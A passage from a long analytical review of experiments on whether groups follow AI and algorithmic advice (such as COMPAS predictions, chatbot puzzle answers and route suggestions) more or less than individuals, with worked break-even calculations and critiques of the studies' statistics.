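| 2 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Pairs moved toward the advice less than individuals every time, and it made no significant difference whether they had first estimated alone. Estimating alone first did make them more accurate, however. On the nine original questions, across all three experiments, individuals missed by 16.2 points on average before seeing any advice, pairs that talked right away by 15.3, and pairs that first estimated alone by 14.2. Because the pairs that talked right away were more accurate than one person but less accurate than two independent people, they should have moved somewhat less than individuals but more than the pairs that first estimated alone.

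Schultze and colleagues concluded that pairs act on a general belief that two people judge better than one, and do not notice when their judgments are no longer independent. This would explain why pairs discounted advice by about the same amount whether or not the accuracy of their first estimate justified it. In the first experiment, pairs were clearly more accurate than individuals on the new questions but no more accurate on the original ones, and they moved less toward the advice than individuals did on both.

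Equal accuracy doesn't prove that a pair should move as far as an individual, though. People may all be wrong for the same reason, for example because pets are common in their neighbourhoods. If the adviser shares the error to the same degree, the three opinions are still equally good, and the pair should still give the advice one third of the weight. The pair should move further only if its members resemble each other more than they resemble the adviser, as they may after a discussion. Comparing pairs that first estimated alone with pairs that did not therefore gives stronger evidence, because both received advice from the same kind of adviser.

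The size of the effect was remarkably regular. Schultze and colleagues predicted that pairs would give advice exactly two thirds of the weight that individuals gave it. Over 303 pairs, the average missed this prediction by less than a tenth of a percentage point, with a margin of error of about one point. The same reasoning gives a rule for a group of any size N:

group's weight of advice = individual's weight × 2 / (N + 1)

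A group of three would move half as far as one person. However, none of these experiments tested groups of three, which, unlike pairs, can have a majority and a minority.

The evidence for the confidence explanation was weaker. Pairs were again more confident than individuals in all three experiments, but this difference accounted for only about a tenth of the difference in weight given to advice, and the link was not statistically significant in two of the experiments. Members of a pair may apply a rule about how much two opinions are worth, without feeling especially sure of the answer.

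### Why AI advice may be different

If two people estimating a number say 30 and 50, they can agree on 40 before anyone advises them. Two people who disagree about whether a defendant will reoffend have no midpoint, so they may need the AI as a tiebreaker. Yes-or-no answers also hide small changes in confidence, so a pair that becomes slightly less sure but keeps its original answer appears to have ignored the advice.

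The pairs in the advice experiments had also written down a joint estimate before they saw the advice. Mercier suggested in 2011 that advice might count for more if a pair saw it before talking, since it could support one member against the other. Minson agreed that the result would be different and expected the advice to act as an anchor. The recidivism groups had not committed to a joint estimate before seeing the advice. The INSEAD working paper *Timing of Algorithmic Advice* reports that teams adopt an algorithm's advice more readily when it comes early.

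It is also harder to say how many people's estimates an algorithm's estimate should count for. The argument that a pair should move two thirds as far as an individual assumes that the adviser is about as good as each member of the pair. If the AI's errors have half the variance of a person's, the best weight on its advice is 0.67 for an individual and 0.5 for a pair of independent people, so the pair should move three quarters as far. If the variance is a quarter of a person's, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.67. The better the AI system, the less it should matter whether one person or two people made the first estimate. A pair that kept applying the two-thirds rule would lose more accuracy as the system improved.

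Experiments with individuals give little reason to think that people discount advice more heavily just because it comes from a machine. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which deals with advice from a process that people cannot inspect, analyses earlier data in which the same advice was labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. People revised their beliefs in much the same way under both labels. *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, a conference paper by Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, including Schultze, reports that people in judge-advisor experiments favoured algorithmic advice. In the three experiments in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, people relied more on an algorithm than on a crowd as the questions became harder. Predicting reoffending is hard, which may partly explain why the recidivism groups were willing to follow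 COMPAS.

People may even count each AI system as one more person when they weigh opinions. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, individuals who saw recommendations from two AI systems at once gave their own forecast roughly a third of the weight, as they would if they counted all three opinions equally. This match may be a coincidence, since the weights depend heavily on how they are calculated. For the personal AI assistant alone, a statistical model fitted to all the forecasts gave a weight of 0.55, while the usual formula, applied to each forecast and averaged, gave 0.41.

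None of these experiments tested pairs. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given pairs and individuals the same numerical recommendation from an algorithm and found that pairs moved less toward it. Ulqinaku and colleagues compared joint and individual decisions, but only about which adviser to choose.

The result that comes closest to showing that groups discount AI advice is from Natali and colleagues' study of logic puzzles, in which a chatbot misled groups less often than individuals. Participants' reports about the chatbot also suggested this, and the researchers concluded that working together had reduced it to a peripheral role. The chatbot still improved the performance of both groups and individuals, and it helped weaker performers more than stronger ones. But groups may have set the chatbot aside once a member had proved the solution, which would not mean they underrated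 its advice.

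## The view that discussion removes bad advice

A group may also follow an AI system less for a good reason, because one member has shown the others that the advice is wrong. In the trivia tournament that Gor and colleagues organized, one question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. A team answered nitrogen. One of its two AI systems then made an arithmetic error and suggested carbon with 93% confidence, but the team kept its answer. The other AI system had also answered nitrogen, but the players could have settled the question without it, since anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can show the others that the answer is element 7, nitrogen.

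On this view, after discussion a group accepts wrong advice only when none of its members can see what is wrong with it. Groups should therefore accept less wrong advice than individuals do, without rejecting more right advice. By contrast, groups that discounted all outside advice would also reject more right advice.

### When one correct member is enough

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin studied how groups combine their members' separate answers into one. If experimenters know what each member thought beforehand, they can test which rule best predicts the group's choice. On mathematical problems, groups come close to the "truth wins" rule, under which the group gives the right answer if at least one member has it. On general knowledge questions, a member who is right usually needs support from a second member. On matters of opinion, the majority tends to prevail.

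The difference lies in how well a member can prove an answer to the others, which Laughlin called its demonstrability. He and Alan Ellis set out four requirements for demonstrability in 1986. The members must agree on a system for judging answers, such as arithmetic. They must have enough information to find the answer. Those who have not found it must know enough to recognize it when someone proposes it. The member who has found it must have the ability, time and motivation to explain it.

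These rules lead to very different results when AI advice is bad. Suppose an AI system gives four people the same wrong answer, and each has a 30% chance of noticing the error, independently of the others.

| How the decision is made | Chance of rejecting the wrong advice |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 30% |
| Four people vote, and a coin settles ties | 22% |
| Two members who notice the error can persuade the rest | 35% |
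| One member who notices the error can persuade the rest | 76% |

Voting does worse than one person because the members who miss the error usually outnumber those who notice it. If truth wins, meaning that one member who notices the error persuades the rest, it does not matter how many missed it. But that member can't persuade the others by proof when the right answer can't be proven, as when people predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If any member who would have rejected a wrong COMPAS prediction when deciding alone had persuaded the others, the recidivism groups would have followed wrong predictions about 21% of the time. They followed them 68% of the time.

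### The selection task

The best-known demonstration uses a logic problem that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose the A and the 4. The right answer is the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could. Only about 10% of people solve the problem when working alone, according to Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier in *Reasoning as a social competence*.

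In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil published an experiment in which 32 students tried the problem alone and 20 groups of five or six tried it together. Only 9% of the individuals found the right answer, compared with 75% of the groups.

Voting can't explain this result, because if five people are each right 9% of the time, their majority is right less than 1% of the time. The "truth wins" model, in which a group succeeds if any member could solve the problem alone, also predicts less success than the groups had. It predicts that 38% of groups of five and 43% of groups of six would succeed. Some groups therefore probably worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone. Moshman and Geil attributed the groups' success to joint reasoning rather than imitation or peer pressure.

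Later experiments found smaller but still large gaps between individuals and groups. Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu reported success rates of 9% for individuals and 50% for groups in 2007, and Mercier and colleagues reported 20% and 63% in 2016. Boku, Yama and Mercier found a similar advantage for groups in Japan in 2018. Using a different logic problem, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues concluded in 2014 that groups did well mainly because members exchanged arguments, and that members' confidence mattered less.

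Such gains can also occur without discussion. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu replaced conversation with competitive auctions, in which participants' interests could conflict. Participants learned as much from the auctions as from ordinary group work and could apply what they had learned to new problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to feedback from payoffs and the pooling of information. Some of the benefit of working in a group may therefore come from seeing what others choose and how it turns out, even if nobody makes a good argument.

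### Why people find fault with one another's arguments

Mercier and Sperber explain the success of groups by arguing that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge other people's attempts at persuasion. When people produce arguments, they look for reasons that support what they already believe, which is called confirmation bias, and settle for weak ones. But they have a motive to check other people's arguments, because accepting a bad one would let the speaker mislead them. Mercier and Sperber call this checking epistemic vigilance. Someone thinking alone therefore tends to defend her first answer, but in a group the others test it.

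In 2016, Trouche and colleagues tested whether people judge their own arguments differently from other people's. Participants wrote arguments for their answers to reasoning problems and later judged arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. Among those who did not notice, more than half (56% and 58% in two experiments) rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it if their answer had been invalid, so they were judging more accurately as well as more harshly.

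The theory also suggests why a colleague's objection might persuade a group when an outsider's estimate doesn't. The pairs who gave an adviser's number too little weight had no argument to consider. A member who points out a mistake in the AI's reasoning gives the others something to check. Many AI systems now explain their recommendations, so people could in principle apply the same vigilance to the AI, with or without a group.

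*Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (2025) applies the theory to groups that use large language models. It proposes research on models that help people prepare for a discussion. Each member would gather evidence for her own position, and the others would then look for its flaws. This works only if members hold different views and criticize one another, since people who already agree often don't examine their shared arguments. That is a serious limitation if everyone in the group has just read the same wrong recommendation.

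The same paper cites evidence of two obstacles to correcting bad advice. Incorrect AI explanations often convince people more than correct ones, and people conform to a smaller majority when it includes a language model. In *More Isn't Always Better*, participants who received advice from several AI systems felt less pressure to conform when one system disagreed with the rest, although wide disagreement confused them. That experiment involved no discussion between people, so it only suggests that a human dissenter might also reduce the pressure to conform.

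### Logic puzzles with a fallible chatbot

The experiment by Natali and colleagues is a natural test of the theory because a member who has solved a logic puzzle can usually prove the answer. The researchers wrote the simulated chatbot's answers and explanations in advance. To earn participants' trust, they had it answer the first nine puzzles correctly and make its six errors from the tenth puzzle onward. For each puzzle, every student first privately chose one of four answers and rated her confidence. Students working alone then saw the chatbot's answer and made a final choice, while those in groups of four had to agree on one answer.

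People working alone with the chatbot got 69% of their final answers right, hardly more than the chatbot's 68%. Groups that talked before seeing its answer got 75%, and groups that talked only after seeing it got 79%. The groups' starting scores, which the researchers calculated by combining members' private first answers weighted by confidence, were only 50% and 58%, respectively.

Natali and colleagues also measured automation bias, which they defined as abandoning a correct first answer for the chatbot's wrong one, and conservatism bias, which they defined as keeping a wrong first answer despite correct advice. Groups showed less automation bias than individuals, but the two did not differ significantly in conservatism bias. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since groups resisted bad advice more than individuals did without clearly resisting good advice more. Group members also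 reported significantly higher trust in AI after the experiment, so they had not simply come to distrust the chatbot.

The evidence is thin, though. Natali and colleagues report six groups, but their statistics imply seven. They give an average of 2.71 women and 1.28 men per group, which fits 19 women and 9 men in seven groups and is impossible with six. The statistical tests also point to seven groups, three that saw the chatbot's answer before talking and four that talked first. But seven groups of four and 22 individuals would make 50 participants, not the 46 they report.

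The tests also treat each puzzle that a group answered as an independent observation, so three groups answering 19 puzzles count as 57 observations. Even with these inflated samples, neither type of group scored significantly higher than the chatbot alone (p = 0.109 and p = 0.300). The reported accuracy tests compare each arrangement with the chatbot, but none compares groups directly with individuals.

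Natali and colleagues describe the difference in automation bias as significant but do not give the rates in their text, so its size is unclear. For groups that talked first, the "first answer" was also one that four people had already agreed on. Members may be less willing to give up an agreed answer than a private guess made in 60 seconds, whether or not the discussion helped them see the chatbot's error.

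### Higher scores and rejected errors

The claim that groups score higher than individuals when both have AI advice is separate from the claim that discussion removes wrong advice in particular.

Discussion may contribute little to the higher scores. If four people who are each right 69% of the time with the chatbot's help voted without talking, and tossed a coin to break ties, the vote would be right 77% of the time, assuming their errors were independent. That is between the scores of the two types of group. A real vote would probably gain less, because members share some errors. Natali and colleagues report no comparison with nominal groups.

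A high score also does not show that a group rejected wrong advice. A group could get 15 of the 19 puzzles right (79%) by correcting only two of the chatbot's six errors, or by correcting all six but missing four puzzles the chatbot got right.

In the groups that talked before seeing the chatbot's advice, the members' combined private answers contained 38 errors out of 76. Discussion without the chatbot reduced these to 32, and the chatbot's advice with further discussion reduced them to 19, so 13 of the 19 corrections came only after the groups had seen the advice. Most of these 13 probably came from correct advice, since wrong advice could only help by making the groups think again. Natali and colleagues nevertheless conclude that talking with peers was the most powerful boost to performance.

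The selection task provides much better evidence that groups outscore individuals on problems with provable answers. But nobody in those experiments received outside advice, so while they show that members correct one another's errors, they don't show whether members would correct an error that a machine had given to all of them. Only the automation bias result from the puzzle experiment addresses this directly, and it comes from at most seven groups.

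### Programmers, managers and trivia players

In other experiments from 2025 and 2026, people also relied less on AI when they worked together, or did better with colleagues than with a chatbot. None isolated the effect of discussion on wrong advice.

One of these, *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026), compared programmers working alone and in pairs. Twenty computer science students had 17 minutes for each of three sets of programming problems. Every student worked once alone with an AI assistant and twice with a partner, either sharing one assistant or having one each. The researchers estimated that the AI wrote 23.1% of the code when students worked alone, and 1.4% and 1.2% when they worked in pairs. The 23.1% estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error from 4% to 67%.

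Students alone also used 83% of the AI's suggestions, against 67% for pairs sharing an assistant and 45% for pairs with one each. A suggestion counted as used even if students only discussed it or asked a follow-up question. The recorded conversations contained some of the checking that the argumentative theory predicts. Justifications of a proposal made up about 5% of what students said when they shared an assistant, 3% when each had one, and none when they worked alone. One student said that her partner "would catch my mistakes that I didn't even think twice about".

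But the students also wanted to avoid embarrassment. One described "a little bit of pressure" not to look reliant on AI in front of another person. This is normative conformity, which would discourage people from using good suggestions as well as bad ones. Daryanto and colleagues did not record which suggestions were right, so lower use could mean better judgment or more reluctance. Students completed a similar number of problem parts in all three conditions (an average of 1.7 alone, and 1.5 and 1.4 in pairs), so the pairs' lower use did not measurably improve their results.

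The effect also depended on whether partners talked. One pair that said little to each other took 56% of its code from the AI, and one of its members attributed this to habit. The role of discussion may help explain why students in Nizamani and colleagues' study of a data analytics course checked AI output less in teams. Partners who share a screen see each other accept suggestions, but members of a project team may not. The partners in all ten programming pairs already knew each other, which might have made it easier to object, or more embarrassing to depend on the AI.

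An article in Harvard Business Review (2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the stock price of the chip company Nvidia. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and made worse forecasts than before, while those who talked with peers became more cautious and improved. Both groups forecast the same stock, so a sharp rise in its price might have favoured the optimists instead. The managers who talked with peers were also not discussing ChatGPT's advice, so their conversations could not correct it. The article recommends combining AI advice with discussion, which the experiment as described did not test.

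The trivia tournament comes closer, because experienced players discussed AI suggestions whose correctness the researchers knew. Teams replaced a right answer with a wrong AI suggestion in 1.7% of cases, and failed to adopt a right suggestion in 3.9%. These appear to be shares of all decisions, so they can't be compared with the overreliance rates in other experiments, which count only cases where the advice was wrong. Gor and colleagues found that the strongest teams were especially likely to stick to a wrong first answer when one AI system agreed with it. They attributed this to overconfidence.

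In the tournament, teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. This fits Laughlin's account, since players can check a clue and point it out to their teammates. But the qualities that made players trust an explanation, such as quotations, did not predict whether the AI was right. Coherent reasoning and a sound understanding of the question were better signs.

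## When following AI advice more makes a group more accurate

Groups that follow AI advice more than individuals do may be more or less accurate as a result, depending on how often the advice is right. In the recidivism experiment by Chiang and colleagues, groups relied on COMPAS more than individuals did and were right 57.8% of the time, against 55.3% for individuals, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.452). A short calculation shows that the difference was small mostly because of how often COMPAS was right, rather than because reliance has little effect on accuracy.

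### The break-even point

Following the AI more often helps on the cases where it is right and does harm on the cases where it is wrong. If a is the share of cases on which the AI is right, and there are only two possible answers, then

groups' gain in accuracy = a × (drop in underreliance) − (1 − a) × (rise in overreliance)

This is the groups' accuracy minus the individuals' accuracy, with each written in terms of overreliance and underreliance. In the recidivism experiment, underreliance was 13 percentage points lower in groups and overreliance 15 points higher. COMPAS was right on 56.7% of the profiles, so the gain should have been

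0.567 × 13 − 0.433 × 15 = 7.4 − 6.5 = 0.9 points

The measured gain was 2.5 points. Rounding in the published rates could explain up to one point of the difference, and the rest is well within the margin of error. Based on the test that Chiang and colleagues report, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 4-point loss to a 9-point gain. Given how much scores varied, their experiment would have needed about 8,000 groups and 8,000 individuals to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of one point, and it had fewer than a hundred of each.

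The gain is zero when

a = (rise in overreliance) / (rise in overreliance + drop in underreliance) = 15 / 28 = 0.54

COMPAS was therefore just accurate enough that following it more made groups more accurate. The table shows what would have happened with a better or worse tool if people had followed it at the same rates.

| AI is right on | Individuals' accuracy | Groups' accuracy | Groups' gain in points |
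|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of cases | 53.4% | 49.6% | −3.8 |
| 57% of cases | 56.1% | 57.1% | +1.0 |
| 80% of cases | 59.8% | 67.2% | +7.4 |
| 95% of cases | 62.2% | 73.8% | +11.6 |

Even where groups gain a lot, they do much worse than the AI would alone. With a tool that is right 80% of the time, a person who accepted every prediction without reading the file would be right 13 points more often than the groups. Groups that reject 24% of right advice can't be right more than 76% of the time, however good the tool is, unless they make up for it by catching the AI's errors. They were no better at that than individuals, who followed right predictions 10 points more often than wrong ones, compared with 8 points for groups.

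*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the same problem in a preregistered experiment with individuals, in which the AI was right on 75% of trials. By the same arithmetic, accuracy is 0.75 times the rate of following right advice plus 0.25 times the rate of overriding wrong advice. Different ways of presenting the advice changed how often participants followed it, but did not help them tell right advice from wrong. If people follow advice more often without getting better at telling right from wrong, they become more accurate when the AI is usually right and less accurate when it is usually wrong.

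### Reliance also depends on the quality of the AI

The table assumes that people would follow a good tool as often as a bad one, which is unlikely, especially if they have seen its record, as participants did in the practice cases. People who had watched a tool get 95% of its predictions right would presumably follow it more often when deciding alone, so groups could not increase that rate by as much. If individuals already accepted 90% of all advice, right or wrong, groups could accept at most 10 points more. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, their accuracy would rise by at most 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. People who had watched a tool get most of its predictions wrong would probably follow it less, and the losses in the top row might shrink too.

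A better tool's errors may also be harder to spot, because it no longer makes the obvious ones. Overreliance could then rise as the tool improved, although it would make fewer wrong predictions. So the table is a better guide to whether groups gain or lose accuracy than to how much they gain or lose.

The break-even point also depends on the kind of task. In Natali and colleagues' logic puzzles, groups resisted bad advice better than individuals did, without clearly resisting good advice more. Such a group does better than individuals however accurate the AI is, because it does not accept more bad advice than they do. A break-even point exists only when a group accepts more of both good and bad advice.

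### Pairs planning a route

In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) varied the difficulty of the task while keeping the AI's accuracy fixed. They recruited 256 people on Prolific, a site for paid online studies, and put them into pairs. Each of the 128 pairs planned three trips, choosing from ten routes the one that best limited both time and cost. The AI suggested the best route for two of the three trips.

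The researchers varied complexity by giving participants either four constraints to consider (such as the length of the route and the fare) or eight (adding, for example, traffic and weather). They varied uncertainty by showing some participants exact values and others ranges or probabilities for things like traffic and seating. They assigned 32 pairs to each of the four combinations.

For every trip, each person first chose a route alone. The two then shared and discussed their choices in a chat, saw the AI's suggestion, and talked again until they agreed. The table gives the averages, with each column combining pairs from both levels of the other factor.

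| | Four constraints | Eight constraints | Exact values | Ranges or probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first choice, alone | 76% | 55% | 87% | 45% |
| Correct final choice, together | 79% | 62% | 91% | 51% |
| Agreement with the AI | 56% | 51% | 65% | 43% |
| Seconds per trip | 483 | 477 | 464 | 500 |
| Seconds after the AI's suggestion | 94 | 100 | 91 | 108 |

Complexity and uncertainty both made pairs less accurate, and uncertainty had a much larger effect. Pairs were more accurate than their members' first choices in every condition. They improved significantly more on complex trips (7 points) than on simple ones (3 points), partly because complex trips had more first mistakes to correct. People fixed about 16% of their first mistakes on complex trips and about 13% on simple ones.

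Salimzadeh and Gadiraju attribute much of this improvement to the AI's suggestion. Because agreement with the AI was about the same on simple and complex trips, they think pairs combined the suggestion with their own judgment instead of just adopting it. But the partners talked to each other after making their first choices and before seeing the AI's suggestion. Nobody recorded what they thought after that discussion, so the improvement could have come from the partner, the AI or both.

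### Pairs that rejected good advice

Uncertainty had a more striking effect on agreement. The AI was right in two of three trips, so a pair that always chose correctly would agree with it 67% of the time. Pairs given exact values agreed with it 65% of the time, but pairs given ranges or probabilities agreed only 43% of the time.

Salimzadeh and Gadiraju do not report overreliance or underreliance, but their averages put limits on underreliance. The AI's suggestion was good on 67% of trips. If the agreement figures refer to final choices, pairs facing uncertainty agreed with the AI on 43% of trips, so they rejected at least 35% of the good suggestions, even if every suggestion they accepted was good. Pairs with exact values chose the wrong route on only 9% of trips. Rejecting a good suggestion always means choosing the wrong route, so these pairs rejected at most 14% of the good suggestions.

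Pairs therefore made the least use of good advice on uncertain trips, where they needed it most. On those trips the AI alone would have been right 67% of the time, against 51% for the pairs, so accepting every suggestion would have raised their accuracy by about 16 points. On trips with exact values, it would have lowered their accuracy by 24 points. The AI was equally accurate on both kinds of trip, but the pairs were much more accurate when the values were exact. Whether a group should follow an AI more depends on how the group's accuracy compares with the AI's, especially on the cases where they disagree.

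This seems to conflict with the recidivism experiment, in which groups facing a hard prediction followed the AI more than individuals did. The route planners had compared answers before seeing the AI's suggestion, which might have made them more attached to their own choice. But the route-planning experiment can't show whether pairs were more stubborn than individuals, because people chose alone only before they saw the advice. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju also paid everyone the same hourly rate whatever their score, which may have given participants little reason to weigh the AI's suggestion carefully.

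### How long the pairs took

Pairs took about eight minutes per trip, regardless of complexity or uncertainty. Only the time they spent after the AI's suggestion changed significantly, increasing by 17 seconds when information was uncertain. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju suggest that uncertainty led to more differing views, which took longer to settle.

The paper also concludes that pairs were more efficient on complex trips, at 0.04 per minute against 0.03 on simple ones. However, dividing its average accuracy by its average total time gives about 0.10 correct choices per minute on simple trips and 0.08 on complex ones. Averaging each pair's ratio can give a different result from dividing the averages, but it is hard to see how it could produce figures less than half as large and in the opposite order. This experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that complexity makes advised pairs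 more efficient.

Pairs took eight minutes, or sixteen minutes of combined working time, while a person choosing alone took about six and a half. On average, the pairs used two and a half times as much working time and were correct about five percentage points more often, a gain that includes the benefit of the AI's advice.

### Complex tasks without AI

Researchers have measured what groups gain for the time they spend more carefully in experiments without AI. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (2021), Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues had people assign students to dormitory rooms. Each student valued each room differently, and participants had to maximize the total value while following rules such as keeping two students apart. The easy version had six students, four rooms and two rules, and the hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The researchers could raise the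 task's complexity by changing only these numbers.

The first phase measured the individual skill of 1,200 people working alone. In the second, 196 groups of three and 234 individuals each did five assignments of different complexity, with up to ten minutes per assignment. Group members could chat and move different students at the same time.

A room plan can't be settled by majority vote, so Almaatouq and colleagues compared the groups with nominal groups of three people who had worked alone, using the result of only one of the three. They chose that person either at random or for being the best scorer, the fastest or the most efficient in the first phase, as a manager might choose one of three employees for a job.

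Groups produced better plans than a randomly chosen person but slightly worse plans than the best scorer. On complex assignments, groups finished sooner than either, and on the most complex ones they were as fast as the fastest person. They had no speed advantage on simple assignments.

Efficiency here means the score divided by elapsed time, even though a group of three uses three people's time. According to MIT Sloan, Almaatouq advises managers who want a workable solution in the least time to give complex problems to a group and simple ones to people working separately, which fits this measure. A manager with a backlog of cases and a fixed number of staff might decide differently.

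The speed advantage may not extend to decisions like those in the recidivism experiment either, because three people can't divide a prediction about one defendant the way they can divide the work of filling rooms.

A later experiment with the same task got the opposite result. In *Better together?*, Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026) had 85 people, mostly students, assign rooms alone or in groups of three over video calls. Groups scored higher than individuals on the easy version (100% of the maximum against 94%) and lower on the hard one (90% against 94%), although the difference on the hard version was not quite significant (p = 0.052). One member shared a screen, so the group probably could not divide the work as easily, and the researchers suspect that the other members made less effort.

 

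The evidence for this reversal is weak because each condition had only seven groups and the statistical tests counted all 21 members separately. Nederhand and colleagues did not measure time or compare the groups with nominal groups.

### What a group gains for its members' time

*Collaborative Problem Solving in Mixed Reality* (2024) summarizes research showing that groups generally need more time per person than individuals but are more likely to finish a task. When groups make decisions with AI advice, the drawback is easiest to see in the number of cases left undecided. In the recidivism experiment, 233 people in 92 groups made 552 predictions and got about 319 right. If the same people had worked alone with the AI and matched the individuals' accuracy, they would have made 1,398 predictions and got about 773 right. The real loss was probably larger, since discussing a case and agreeing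 on it usually takes longer than deciding alone.

For a court that must decide every case well, the number of predictions matters less than the share that are right. But a panel's extra time is justified only if a quicker arrangement would not do as well. One alternative is training. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020) reports an image classification experiment in which training suited to the task led to significant improvements, whether people worked alone or in pairs.

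Groups that talked can also be compared with the same people voting without talking. If the members of the recidivism groups had voted this way, with a coin toss when a pair disagreed, they would have followed about 54% of wrong predictions and 66% of right ones. With a tool that is right 57% of the time, they would have been right 57.4% of the time, compared with 57.1% for groups that talked, so on these figures discussion did not improve accuracy. With a tool that is right 80% of the time, voters would reach 62.0% and groups that talked 67.2%, but only because the groups would follow the AI more, which one person could do without discussion.

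These are calculations, because neither Chiang and colleagues nor Salimzadeh and Gadiraju ran a condition in which three advised people voted without discussion.

### A second person who only breaks ties

The closest evidence comes from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which tested a procedure without discussion. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides. The result is the same as a majority vote among the two people and the AI. It is also the same as letting the AI settle a disagreement between the two people, as some of the recidivism groups did, except that here nobody sees the advice before judging.

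Berger and colleagues took ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest, and calculated what the procedure would have given for every possible pair of people. They then compared its accuracy with that of single people who had seen the AI's advice.

The procedure was more accurate than one advised person in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points overall. It did 10.4 points better when the AI was right and 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong. By the break-even formula, these effects cancel out at an AI accuracy of 53%, nearly the same as the 54% for the recidivism groups. The AI systems in these datasets were right 77% of the time on average, so the gains well outweighed the losses.

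Adding a second person can produce the pattern seen in the recidivism groups, with more right answers when the AI is right and fewer when it is wrong, even if the two people never speak. This happened mainly because advised people rarely changed their minds. When the AI correctly disagreed with them, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while a second person who had not seen the advice agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI wrongly disagreed with them, they kept their right answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

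The procedure also takes much less of people's time than a discussion. The second person had to judge only the cases on which the first person and the AI disagreed, which ranged from 22% to 49% of cases across datasets. The average was about a third, so the procedure takes about 1.3 judgments per case, compared with three judgments plus the time to talk for a group of three.

However, the procedure depends on people who can do the task without help. In one dataset, people without AI advice correctly judged whether hotel reviews were genuine only 51% of the time. The procedure did worse there than individuals who saw the AI's advice with certain kinds of explanation. Participants in the recidivism pilot did no better than chance without COMPAS, so a second person's unaided judgment would have been no more useful than a random guess.

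Berger and colleagues did not test groups that talk, so their results can't show whether discussion would have caught more of the AI's errors. A direct test would give the same advice to individuals, to groups of three who vote without talking, and to groups of three who discuss. Any difference in accuracy would be very hard to detect with a tool as weak as COMPAS. With a tool that is right 80% of the time, the predicted gap between voting and discussing is about five points. Roughly 300 groups in each condition would be enough to detect that gap if scores varied as much as they did in the recidivism experiment.

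## The order of independent judgment, AI advice and discussion

Groups can treat the same advice about the same case differently depending on when they see it. The recidivism groups saw the COMPAS prediction immediately and often followed it, while the route planners saw the AI's suggestion only after comparing their own answers and rejected much of it on uncertain trips. The tasks also differed, so this comparison can't show how much the order mattered.

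A group can combine independent judgment, advice and discussion in four main ways.

| Order | What it protects | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Advice at once: advice, then discussion | Time, and the chance to use good advice from the start | Opinions that members would have formed without the AI, and any record of them |
| Advice before discussion: private answers, advice, discussion | Each member's first opinion, and time to discuss the advice | Some disagreement, since members may move towards the AI before they speak |
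| Advice after discussion: private answers, discussion, advice | The members' own reasoning about the case | Some good advice, since the group already has an answer to defend |
| Advice on disagreement: private answers, then advice only if members disagree | Time, and the independence of groups that agree | The chance to correct an error that all members share |

The last three take longer because everyone must judge each case before the group begins. In return, a member who disagrees with the AI has her own answer in writing, which may make it easier for her to speak up.

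### Early recommendations

In the first of two laboratory experiments in *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, teams worked on a prediction task and received an algorithm's advice early, later or not at all. They made better decisions when the advice came earlier, because they adopted it more readily. But early advice also reduced the effort they put into making sense of the problem together, including working out which facts predicted the outcome.

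The second experiment replicated these results and also varied the quality of the algorithm. When the algorithm was poor, early advice made teams perform worse. They relied on the algorithm more and had done less of the reasoning that might have exposed its errors.

INSEAD's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is unclear how inaccurate an algorithm must be before early advice does harm. If early advice only made teams follow the algorithm more, by the same amount whether the algorithm was right or wrong, it would do harm when the algorithm was wrong in more than half of the cases where early advice changed the team's answer. Since early advice also weakened the teams' own reasoning, it could probably do harm even with a somewhat better algorithm.

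*Timing of Algorithmic Advice* also argues that late advice helps teams build expertise over the long term. This is plausible, because a team that has worked out why some cases turn out badly can use that knowledge on later cases or when the algorithm is unavailable. But in a laboratory experiment, it is harder to show that team members were still better at the task months later than to show that the team reasoned more.

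Research on individuals suggests that AI advice may displace attention to other information. INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Better Harness the Wisdom of the Crowd* describes a study by Michael Freeman and Liang Xinyu in which radiologists evaluated chest X-rays with varying access to AI predictions and the patient's clinical history. With AI, the radiologists remained active but engaged less with the history, and their assessments stayed closer to the AI's prediction. This matters because a patient's history is often the kind of information that people are supposed to add to an algorithm's judgment.

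### Early facts

An AI system can also give a team facts without recommending an answer, and early help of this kind seems to encourage discussion. In *It depends on the timing* (Yan and Gurkan, 2023), 47 teams of four ranked five new energy drinks by likely profit. Each member received only 14 of the 25 relevant pieces of information, so the team had to pool what its members knew. Groups are often bad at this because members tend to talk about the facts they all have and leave out the ones that only they know.

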